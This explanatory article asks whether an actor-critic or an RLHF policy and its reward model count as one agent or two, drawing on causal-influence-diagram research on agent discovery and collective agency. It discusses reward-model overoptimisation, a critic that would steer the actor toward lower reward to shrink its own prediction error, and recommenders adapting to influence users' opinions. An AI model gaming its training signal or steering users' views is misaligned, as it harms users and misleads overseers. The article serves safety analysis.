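# Is a policy and its critic, or its reward model, one agent or two?

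## Policies, critics and reward models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings return a number that grades the result, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make high grades more likely. Many such systems contain two neural networks, one that picks actions and one that scores them. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in roughly this way. Researchers who study the incentives of AI systems have given different answers about whether such a pair is one agent with one goal or two agents with different goals.

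### Policy, reward and value

A policy is a rule for acting. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it as a function that maps each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions, and illustrates it with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

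$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left( \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \right)$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Value is a forecast of return. Suppose the room is at 60°F. The reward is 0 for now whether the heater is on or off, but switching it on has the higher value because the room will soon be warm enough to earn a reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing reward with value first among practical pitfalls. The confusion is especially harmful here because reward comes from outside the policy and its critic, while value is an estimate that some part of the system has to learn and can get wrong.

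### One actor-critic update

Actor-critic methods use a separate network for that estimate. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the network that learns to predict the reward that actions will bring. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the smallest version of this set-up, in which the actor makes a single choice and the episode then ends. The critic stores a predicted reward $Q(a)$ for each available action $a$. One update runs as follows.

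1. The actor takes an action $a$.
2. The action changes the state of the environment, and the new state determines a reward $r$.
3. The training procedure compares the critic's prediction $Q(a)$ with $r$ and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error $(r - Q(a))^2$.
4. The procedure then adjusts the actor, making actions with a high $Q$ more probable.

The reward enters only at step 3. At step 4 the actor adjusts according to the critic's predictions, which can push it towards the worse action. Suppose, for example, that the true rewards are 0.8 for going left and 0.3 for going right, that the critic initially predicts 0.2 and 0.5, and that each correction halves the gap between prediction and reward. The actor goes right and receives 0.3, so the critic's prediction for right drops from 0.5 to 0.4. That is still higher than its prediction for left, so the actor shifts further towards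 right. The prediction for left rises from 0.2 to 0.5 only when the actor happens to try left, and from then on the updates push the actor towards left. Over many rounds, provided the actor keeps trying both actions, the pair settles on the action with the higher reward. At any given moment, though, the actor is shifting towards the action the critic rates higher, while the critic is reducing its own prediction error.

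Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) begin their argument in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* with the observation that neither the policy nor the critic maximises reward, yet together they intuitively seem to pursue it.

### Learning the reward from people

So far the environment has supplied the reward. It supplies none for a task like "write a helpful answer", so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned substitute. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. The process starts with a pretrained language model that has already learned to follow instructions by training on about 13,000 prompts with human demonstrations.

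The next step is to collect comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them four to nine responses to the same prompt, and asked them to rank the responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

OpenAI then fitted a reward model to the pairs. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To connect that number to human choices, the fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

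$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. Equal scores imply a coin toss, a gap of 1 implies a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response wins, and a gap of 2 implies 88%. Fitting means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, or equivalently minimising

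$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big( \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big) \Big)$$

This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average.

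In a test with labellers split into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, which was 72.6%. A policy that trains against a reward model's score is still training against an imperfect estimate of what a few dozen people preferred.

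After the fit, the engineers freeze the reward model, meaning that training no longer updates it, and turn to the policy. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. Lambert points out that the completion has no influence on which prompt comes next, so the usual chain of states collapses into a single step. This gives RLHF the same one-step shape as the small actor-critic problem above, if one treats the whole response as the action. The policy's training objective is the score minus a penalty:

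$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left( r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much this movement lowers the score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports runs with $\beta$ at 0.05. At that setting, a response loses about 0.12 points of score if the trained policy is ten times as likely to produce it as the reference policy is.

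Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which is continuing to train after higher reward-model scores stop meaning better responses by the standard the scores stand for. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty works by keeping the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more likely to be right.

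Freezing the reward model is optional, and a frozen model stays fixed for only one round of training, though a project may run several. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can collect new comparisons on the current best policy, fit a new reward model, train the policy again, and repeat. In the early RLHF experiments of 2017 that Lambert describes, the reward predictor kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained on its output.

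### A third network

Ouyang and colleagues still used a critic, because they trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that uses a critic to improve a policy in small steps. In work on language models, the critic is usually called the value model. It takes an unfinished response and predicts the return that the finished one will earn under the current policy. Training reduces the squared error between this prediction and the actual return. Both Ouyang and colleagues and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* start the critic as a copy of the reward model.

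So a PPO run can contain three learned components: the policy, the reward model and the critic. (The reference policy is a fourth network, but it is only an old copy of the policy.) The critic and the reward model are easy to confuse because they may start with identical weights and both assign a number to text. The reward model's score is the reward for this stage of training, even if it measures quality poorly. The critic predicts that reward, minus the penalty, and keeps learning as the policy changes. Incoming rewards correct the critic's errors, but correcting a frozen reward model requires more human judgements.

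PPO's critic also differs a little from the one in the small example. It rates the text so far, whereas the critic in the example rated each possible action. The update makes a token (a word or piece of a word) more probable when the outcome after it is better than the critic predicted, so the update depends on the observed reward as well as the critic's ratings. Conclusions from the one-step example therefore need checking before they are applied to a language model.

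RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert places it between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some current recipes leave out the critic, the reward model or both.

### Drawing who decides and for what

Counting the agents in such a system requires a notation that distinguishes decisions from other events, and causal influence diagrams provide one. In these graphs, arrows stand for causal influence and the shape of a node shows its type. A square is a decision node, a variable that an agent sets. A circle is a chance node, a variable that no agent sets and whose value follows fixed probabilities. A diamond is a utility node, a variable that an agent tries to maximize. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. When a diagram has several agents, each has its own colour, and the underlying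 model is called a causal game.

Kenton and colleagues explain the idea with a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. Its decision, $D$, is whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the opposite side otherwise. Its resulting position, $X$, is a chance node. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The diagram is the chain $D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$.

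The mouse finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$ if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left, so a sensible mouse goes right. The chain does not show why it does so, or what it would do if the ice or the cheese were different, so Kenton and colleagues give every variable in the chain a mechanism variable, which fixes how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of $X$ is the slipperiness $p$, the mechanism of $U$ is the cheese probability $q$, and the mechanism of $D$ is the mouse's decision rule. The result is a mechanised causal graph, which can also have arrows between the mechanisms.

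Most causal modelling assumes there are no such arrows. The physical law that links altitude to air temperature, for example, is the same in every country, even though altitudes differ. But a decision rule can change when other mechanisms do. If we move the cheese so that $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the mouse learns of this, it starts going left. It also changes its choice if we make the ice so slippery that it usually lands on the wrong side. Arrows therefore run from the mechanisms of $U$ and $X$ to the mechanism of $D$. Kenton and colleagues define an agent by this response, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. They also give an algorithm that finds agents by looking for such responses in experiments.

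Moving the cheese can change the mouse's rule only if the mouse learns of the move before settling on that rule. Suppose somebody moves the cheese afterwards, without the mouse knowing. The mouse goes right as before and finds the cheese 30% of the time. Had it known before settling on a rule, it would have gone left and found the cheese 70% of the time. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) formalises this distinction. A pre-policy intervention comes before the agents choose their decision rules, acts on a mechanism variable, and can change those rules. A post-policy intervention comes after they choose, acts on an ordinary variable such as the mouse's position, and leaves the rules unchanged.

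The distinction has a practical meaning if the mouse is put on the ice many times and learns from earlier trials. A change counts as a change to a mechanism if it holds in every trial, so that the mouse has time to adjust to it, rather than in only one trial after the mouse's learning has settled.

Whether a machine-learning system meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent depends on what one counts as part of the system. Most trained policies are frozen when people use them, and a frozen policy will not adjust if its actions begin to have different effects, so Kenton and colleagues generally don't call it an agent on its own. The training process does meet their definition, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The debate over whether an actor and a critic are one agent or two is mostly about the pair during training.

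### The question and three answers

Kenton and colleagues' analysis of the one-step actor-critic supports the view that a method for discovering agents should count a policy and the network that scores it as two agents, because they have different goals. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues defend counting them as one agent on the ground that a simpler model with a single reward-maximising agent correctly predicts how the pair behaves under the interventions that matter. A third view is that there is no number to discover until somebody has chosen which variables to model. It draws on a remark in *Discovering Agents* that whether a node is identified as a decision or a utility depends on what else is in the graph.

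The choice matters because people use these diagrams to predict what a system will try to influence. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents causal influence diagrams as a way to see risks before training begins. Under the usual test for a diagram with one agent, the agent has an incentive to control a variable if the variable lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. The mouse's position lies on such a path, and the mouse does care where it ends up. But applying the test requires first specifying which nodes are decisions and which utility belongs to which decision.

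An error at that point can reverse the result. In 2019 Paul Christiano suggested to the *Discovering Agents* team a diagram of the actor-critic system that looks reasonable and treats only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, neither the state of the environment nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to its utility, so by the test, the critic has no incentive to influence either one. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect because the trained system is, in any practical sense, trying to influence both. Drawing the pair as a single agent that acts to obtain reward puts the state directly on the path. If the pair is drawn as two agents, the single-agent test no longer applies, and Kenton and colleagues say that a new concept would have to capture the influence that actor and critic exert jointly. If the state includes something people don't want the system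 to influence, such as a user's opinions, an analyst who starts from the critic-only diagram will wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence it.

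## The case for two agents

Christiano's diagram is wrong because a person decided by inspection which node was the agent. Kenton and colleagues propose identifying agents by experiment instead. When they apply their procedure to the one-step actor-critic, they find two decisions that serve different utilities and conclude that the correct diagram contains two agents.

### Adaptation as the mark of an agent

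Kenton and colleagues define agents by how they adapt, which excludes systems that do something useful by luck. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that has found its most profitable price, by contrast, would change it on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

As long as nothing changes, both the rock and the firm do the best thing possible for some goal, so we can't tell which one is an agent by watching them. Kenton and colleagues make this point against an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg, under which a system is an agent if naming an objective gives a much shorter description of its behaviour. That definition may wrongly include the rock. It also fails when the behaviour is a single two-way choice, because the description is already too short to compress.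 The actor in the small actor-critic makes such a choice, but an experimenter can still check whether the choice changes when its consequences do.

### Finding what responds to what

The procedure starts with leave-one-out causal discovery. To find out whether an arrow runs from a variable $W$ to a variable $V$, the experimenter fixes every other variable, changes $W$, and checks whether $V$ changes. If $V$ changes under at least one setting of the others, the experimenter draws the arrow. Fixing the others blocks every indirect route, so each arrow represents a direct influence. The experimenter does this for the ordinary variables and for their mechanisms, which are written with a tilde, so $\tilde{S}$ is the mechanism of $S$.

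In a learning system, an arrow between mechanisms summarises many rounds of ordinary cause and effect. Kenton and colleagues show this with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in round two depends on its choice and reward in round one, and that reward depends on the reward mechanism. If we leave the individual rounds out of the graph, an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy remains. To test an actor-critic in this way, an experimenter would change the environment in every episode, stop one of the two networks from learning, train the other until it settled, and compare it with its earlier version.

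An arrow between mechanisms shows that a decision rule adapts, but not for what purpose. The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the ice matters to it only as an obstacle. The procedure therefore adds two checks for each arrow $\tilde{W} \rightarrow \tilde{V}$. Both make some variable no longer depend on its causes, through a lasting change that the learner can adjust to.

- The experimenter makes everything that $W$ directly affects ignore $W$. If $\tilde{V}$ still responds to changes in $\tilde{W}$, then $W$ matters for its own sake and not only for its effects.
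- The experimenter makes everything that $V$ directly affects ignore $V$. If $\tilde{V}$ now stops responding to $\tilde{W}$, then it was responding because of what $V$ could bring about.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks a terminal edge. The arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule fails, because once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice. The arrow from the cheese mechanism passes, because the utility has no effects of its own to cut, and the mouse stops responding to the cheese once its choice of direction no longer affects where it ends up.

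The terminal edges then determine the diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by a chain of terminal edges get the same colour, and each colour stands for one agent.

### The actor-critic under the procedure

The actor-critic has six ordinary variables. The actor chooses an action $A$, which affects the state $S$, which in turn determines the reward $R$. The critic chooses $Q$, a list with one predicted reward for each action. The remaining two variables are the actor's utility $Y$ and the critic's utility $W$:

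$$Y = Q(A), \qquad W = -(R - Y)^2$$

Jørgensen and colleagues write this system out with two actions, two states and a reward of 0 or 1, which makes it easy to try numbers. Suppose the chance of reaching state 1 is 0.2 after action 0 and 0.9 after action 1, and the chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. The expected rewards are then

$$Q(0) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.24$$
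$$Q(1) = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.73$$

An accurate critic reports (0.24, 0.73), and the actor picks action 1. The critic can't do better than this report, because when a reward arrives with probability $p$ and the critic predicts $y$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big((R - y)^2\big) = p(1-p) + (p - y)^2$$

which is smallest at $y = p$.

Suppose the two state probabilities are swapped, so that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and action 1 does so with probability 0.2. Action 1 is now the worse choice. But if the critic stays fixed at its old report, the swap doesn't change the actor's utility, which is still 0.73 for action 1 and 0.24 for action 0. The actor therefore keeps picking action 1, although the expected reward has dropped to 0.24.

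It has changed the critic's. With the actor fixed at action 1, the old prediction of 0.73 now has an expected squared error of about 0.42, and lowering the prediction to 0.24 cuts the error to about 0.18. A critic that learns the new values for both actions moves its predictions to (0.73, 0.24). If the actor can then respond too, it switches to action 0.

| What adapts after the swap | Critic's report | Action | Chance of state 1 | Expected reward |
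|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor only | (0.24, 0.73) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Critic only | (0.73, 0.24) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Both | (0.73, 0.24) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

So there is an arrow from $\tilde{S}$ to $\tilde{Q}$ but none from $\tilde{S}$ to $\tilde{A}$. The actor adjusts to the environment only because the critic adjusts first, and leave-one-out discovery doesn't count such indirect effects.

The two checks show that the critic responds to the state only because the state affects the reward. The arrow from $\tilde{S}$ to $\tilde{Q}$ isn't terminal. If the chance of a reward were 0.5 in both states, an accurate critic would report 0.5 for both actions, however likely each state was.

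The arrow from $\tilde{Y}$ to $\tilde{A}$ is terminal. If we return to the original environment and reverse the actor's utility, so that $Y = -Q(A)$, the actor switches to action 0, because $-0.24$ is greater than $-0.73$. It would still switch if $W$ did not depend on $Y$, so its response doesn't depend on $Y$'s effect on the critic's error. If the action had no effect on $Y$, the actor would have no reason to switch. This makes $A$ a decision and $Y$ its utility.

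A similar experiment pairs $Q$ with $W$. If we reverse the sign of $W$, so that large errors raise the critic's reward, and keep its reports between 0 and 1, the best report becomes (1, 0). $W$ has no effects to cut, and the critic would stop responding if $Y$ ignored its report. The arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{Q}$ is therefore terminal too.

The number of agents now depends on whether a terminal edge joins one pair to the other, and two arrows might do so. The first exists because the actor's rule responds to the critic's rule, since a different report can change the best action. This response would vanish if $Y$ ignored $Q$, so the arrow isn't terminal. The second exists because the critic's rule responds to the mechanism of $Y$. If $Y$ became $1 - Q(A)$, for example, the critic would have to report (0.76, 0.27) to make $Y$ match the expected reward. If this arrow were terminal, it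 would link all four variables and give them one colour. But once $W$ ignores $Y$, the critic gains nothing by adjusting its report, so this arrow isn't terminal either. The terminal edges therefore leave two separate pieces, $\{A, Y\}$ and $\{Q, W\}$, which the procedure colours as two agents.

### What the result assumes

In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) say the procedure works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The 2022 abstract lacked this qualification. The procedure relies on five assumptions.

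1. Each agent forms a connected piece of its own. Draw a link from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it affects, leaving out any that it affects only by way of another of that agent's utilities. Each connected piece of the resulting graph must contain all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each.
2. Every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it might face, whichever mechanisms the experimenter has changed.
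3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so an agent never switches between equally good decision rules for no reason. Jørgensen and colleagues' equations, for instance, make the actor choose action 1 whenever the critic rates both actions equally.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges. A mechanism that isn't a decision rule may respond to other mechanisms, but not for the sake of what its variable brings about.
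5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, including not at all.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under these assumptions. Under weaker conditions, it still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

The proof assumes a system that already contains agents with utilities and shows that the experiments would reveal them, so it can't establish that a real critic pursues accuracy. Kenton and colleagues assume this in their example when they model the actor as following the critic's advice and the critic as minimising its own error. The one-step update supports this model because it can move the actor towards a worse action while the critic is still inaccurate. A description that gave the actor the true reward as its utility would not predict that move.

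The actor and critic can each maximise their own utility and still reach a bad outcome. Suppose, in the original environment, that the actor always takes action 0 and the critic reports (0.24, 0). The actor is maximising its utility, since 0.24 is greater than 0. The critic is too, because its prediction for action 0 is correct and the actor never tests its false prediction for action 1. Neither gains by changing alone, so the expected reward stays at 0.24 when it could be 0.73. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this case by writing equations in which the critic is accurate about both actions, but in training the actor has to keep trying both for the critic to become accurate.

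A critic that could anticipate the actor's reaction would prefer this outcome. Its lowest possible expected squared error is about 0.20 when the actor takes action 1 and about 0.18 when the actor takes action 0, because rewards after action 0 are rarer but slightly more predictable. Reporting (0.24, 0) would lead the actor to take action 0, raising the critic's utility but cutting the pair's reward by two-thirds. Jørgensen and colleagues call this first mover rationality, where an agent chooses its rule expecting the others to adapt to it.

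Kenton and colleagues' assumptions rule out such strategies. In another of their examples, an agent can affect its own utility only by influencing another agent's decision rule, and the procedure fails to detect that agent. They leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence. The ordinary critic update gives little reason to expect a critic to learn it, since the update corrects the prediction for an action the actor has already taken and doesn't count the effect on later actions. Still, the example is a strong argument for keeping the two utilities separate. If the critic became better at pursuing its own utility, the pair could earn less reward, and a diagram with reward as the only goal can't represent that conflict.

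The assumption about what the experimenter can change is hard to meet in practice. In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' online post about the paper, a co-author guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The actor-critic, with six variables and six mechanisms, has 132 ordered pairs to check. But for each pair, the procedure as written may need to try every combination of settings of the other ten, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. The co-author conceded that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. On this account, the experiments are useful mainly because someone could run them in principle, which gives a disagreement about a diagram a definite meaning. For a system as small as the actor-critic, the results can be worked out on paper.

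### Who has an incentive to influence the state?

People draw these diagrams to predict what a system will try to influence, and a count of two agents may be correct but of little help in doing so. The single-agent path test looks for an instrumental control incentive, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes as formalizing the intuitive idea of which variables an agent "wants" to influence.

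The path matters because an agent may benefit from a change it cannot make. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for ignoring this and overstating the incentives that shape an agent's policy. For example, if the critic could set the state directly, it would choose state 0, where its lowest possible squared error is 0.09, over state 1, where it is 0.16. But in the diagram its report does not affect the state, so under the newer definition it has no incentive to control the state.

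In Christiano's critic-only diagram, the path from decision to utility is $Q \rightarrow Y \rightarrow W$. The test misses the state and the reward because they affect $W$ along a path that starts at the action, which this diagram treats as a chance variable. Christiano objected that if a reasonable-looking diagram can give such an answer, incentive analysis with these diagrams is unreliable.

Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong because it fails to show $A$ as a decision and $Y$ as its utility, and that their procedure would have caught the mistake. In the relevant experiment, which reverses the utility, the actor changes its action in response to the change in the mechanism of $Y$, as a true chance variable would not.

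This explains the error in Christiano's diagram, but correcting the diagram isn't enough to get the right answer about the state. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the single-agent test finds no incentive for the actor to influence the state either. The actor's path is $A \rightarrow Y$, which bypasses the state, and the critic's path is unchanged. An analyst who draws both agents correctly but tests them one at a time will still conclude that neither has an incentive to influence the state.

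Kenton and colleagues therefore call for a new concept that covers joint influence. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* also lists extending incentive analysis to several agents as future work. It suggests asking whether the game has any rational outcome in which a particular agent has a given incentive. That question is about one agent at a time, so answering it might not capture joint influence.

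Such a concept would need to detect the pattern in the swap results. Before the swap, the pair reaches state 1 with probability 0.9. If only one network is allowed to adapt afterwards, the probability falls to 0.2. If both are allowed to adapt, it returns to 0.9. The pair steers towards state 1 even when the route changes, but neither network can do this while the other is fixed.

The mechanised graph contains this information, which the diagram of decisions and utilities leaves out. A change in the environment reaches the actor's rule along the path from $\tilde{S}$ to $\tilde{Q}$ to $\tilde{A}$. Kenton and colleagues interpret a similar path in a content recommender as goal-directed influence. *Agent Incentives* (2021) had proposed training such a system on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on actual clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's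 opinions. The standard test detected no such incentive in this design, because the user's later opinions don't lie on the path from recommendation to predicted clicks.

Kenton and colleagues found that the result depends on where the predictions come from. If engineers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions will change the predictions, and through them the recommender's policy. The system adapts to how it influences people, although its diagram shows no incentive to influence them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if no mechanism outside the decisions has incoming arrows. Christiano's diagram also fails this condition, because it represents the actor as a chance variable although the actor's rule responds to the critic's rule.

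By the same reasoning, the path from the state mechanism through the critic to the actor is evidence that the pair influences the state in a goal-directed way. A multi-agent concept of incentive could start from such paths, but it would have to specify whose incentive this is, since the path runs through two agents and neither one's utility depends on the state in the way the pair's behaviour does. Until someone supplies that concept, the two-agent diagram is better for describing how the networks adjust than for predicting what they will influence. The coarser one-agent diagram, which Kenton and colleagues also accept as accurate, shows the incentive immediately.

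### When agents share a utility

The actor and critic receive different colours because their utilities are separate. Kenton and colleagues also describe a case in which the colouring rule gives the wrong count. In an assistance game, a human and a robot take turns acting, and both aim for the outcome that the human prefers. Only the human knows what that preference is, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. Each makes two decisions, and all four affect one shared utility.

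Terminal edges run from the mechanism of that utility to all four decision rules, so the whole graph is one connected piece. The rule therefore gives every decision the same colour, which merges the human and the robot into one agent. Kenton and colleagues believe the mechanised graph is correct here and that the error arises when the rule turns it into a diagram of agents. The game violates their assumption that each agent forms a separate connected piece.

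Two parties with exactly the same goal can't always be treated as one agent, as a small example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and they share a utility of 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so agents that respond only to each other's current choice can stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both, so a model that treats the pair as one agent would wrongly predict that they always get 2.

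Kenton and colleagues suggest a possible fix, which they leave to future work. It is based on a condition called sufficient recall, under which the arrows between a single agent's decision rules never form a loop. In the small example, each agent's best choice depends on the other's, so the arrows do form a loop, and under this condition the two would count as separate agents.

The colouring rule currently counts separate goals more reliably than separate decision-makers. If an engineer trained two networks to maximise a single shared utility, the rule would count them as one agent, even if each made its decisions without seeing what the other knew. This limits what the result for the actor-critic means but doesn't undermine it, because $Y$ and $W$ are different quantities and no terminal edge connects them.

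## The case for one agent

The colouring rule separates the actor from the critic because the two networks adjust towards different quantities. Someone who watched only the system's behaviour would describe it as one agent pursuing reward. After each change in the environment, a well-trained system settles on the action that now earns the most reward, even though neither network has reward as its utility. People often say, similarly, that a country wants something or that a company is pursuing a new strategy, without supposing that every citizen or employee shares the aim, and such descriptions can predict well. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour.

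Kenton and colleagues had already drawn a one-agent diagram that fits this criterion. It contains only the chain $A \rightarrow S \rightarrow R$, where the action is the only decision and the reward is the only utility. It leaves out the critic's report and the two separate utilities, $Y$ and $W$. They accept this coarser diagram as accurate, and by the path test, it has an incentive to control the state.

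They don't derive it from the detailed diagram, though. Their bandit example shows how to remove and merge variables in one case, and they leave the general problem to future work. The missing derivation matters because Christiano's critic-only diagram also looked like a reasonable simplification. Jørgensen and colleagues provide one by defining agency in a way that applies to both coarse and detailed models, then proving that the coarse diagram makes the same predictions as the detailed one.

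### An agent at any level of detail

The definition starts from a single mechanism, such as the mouse's decision rule. The settings of all the other mechanisms form its context. Given a utility and a context, a rationality relation lists the decision rules that a rational agent could adopt. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response, which allows only the rules with the highest expected utility in that context:

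$$\mathcal{R}^{BR}(\tilde{c}) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s},\,\tilde{c}}\big(U(V)\big)$$

Here $\tilde{c}$ is the context, $\tilde{s}$ is a candidate rule, and $U(V)$ is the utility, a function of the model's ordinary variables. A mechanism is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility, if it adopts one of the listed rules in every context. The mouse's rule qualifies under best response with a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese, because it picks the better direction for every combination of ice and cheese.

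On its own, this definition excludes nothing. If the utility is always 0, every rule is as good as every other, so even a rock best-responds to it. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a description makes no false predictions, but also no informative ones. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts, which rules out the rock.

That condition restricts the behaviour but not the utility, so a mechanism that changed erratically between contexts would still count as a non-trivial agent with a utility of 0. The claim that an actor-critic is one agent has content because it names a particular utility. If that utility is reward, the claim predicts which action the system will take in every environment, and a single action worse than an available alternative would refute it.

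### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model that gives the same results as a detailed one for a stated set of interventions. Earlier work on abstraction dealt with models without agents. Jørgensen and colleagues extend it to models whose mechanisms respond to one another, and call the result a mechanised abstraction. To connect the two models, an analyst must specify the following.

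- **A variable alignment** assigns one or more detailed variables to each variable of the simple model. No detailed variable may serve two simple ones, but some may serve none.
- **Value mappings** translate the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones.
- **Intervention mappings** translate changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. An analyst may leave some changes untranslated, and the simple model then makes no claim about them.

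The simple model is a mechanised abstraction if it satisfies a consistency condition:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathrm{S}(\widetilde{\mathcal{M}};\,\tilde{y})}\big(\tau(V)\big) = \mathbb{P}_{\mathrm{S}(\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^*;\,\omega(\tilde{y}))}\big(V^*\big)$$

The asterisk marks the simple model, $\tau$ stands for the value mappings, $\omega$ for the intervention mappings, and S for a model's solutions, the settings at which all its mechanisms are consistent with each other. On the left, we make a change $\tilde{y}$ in the detailed model, let every other mechanism respond, and translate the outcome. On the right, we translate the change first and make it in the simple model. Both sides must give the same probabilities for every change that $\omega$ covers, including no change. If a game has several solutions, the two sets of outcomes must match. The abstraction is strong if every possible setting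 of the simple mechanisms also corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

Jørgensen and colleagues put no further limits on $\omega$ because they think any limits should come from the particular application. This allows a very elaborate mapping that does most of the predicting by itself. The actor-critic proof avoids that problem because its mappings leave every value unchanged.

### The actor-critic as a reward maximiser

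The alignment for the actor-critic matches the action, state and reward of the simple model with their namesakes in the detailed one. The critic's report and the two utilities have no counterpart. Write $s_a$ for the chance of reaching state 1 after action $a$, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ for the chances of a reward in states 0 and 1. The detailed model then has two decision rules:

$$Q(a) = (1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1$$
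$$A = 1 \ \text{ if } \ Q(0) \le Q(1), \ \text{ otherwise } \ A = 0$$

The simple model has one:

$$A^* = 1 \ \text{ if } \ (1 - s_0)\,r_0 + s_0\,r_1 \,\le\, (1 - s_1)\,r_0 + s_1\,r_1, \ \text{ otherwise } \ A^* = 0$$

Proposition 17 states that the simple model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed one and that its single decision rule is a best-response agent whose utility is the reward.

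1. Every setting of the simple mechanisms corresponds to the same setting of the detailed ones, because the mappings change nothing. If the abstraction holds at all, it is therefore strong.
2. Suppose somebody sets the state and reward chances to any values they like. Substituting the critic's rule into the actor's rule produces exactly the rule of the simple model, so both models choose the same action. They then also agree on the probabilities of each state and reward. The argument is much the same if somebody sets only some of these chances, or sets the action directly.
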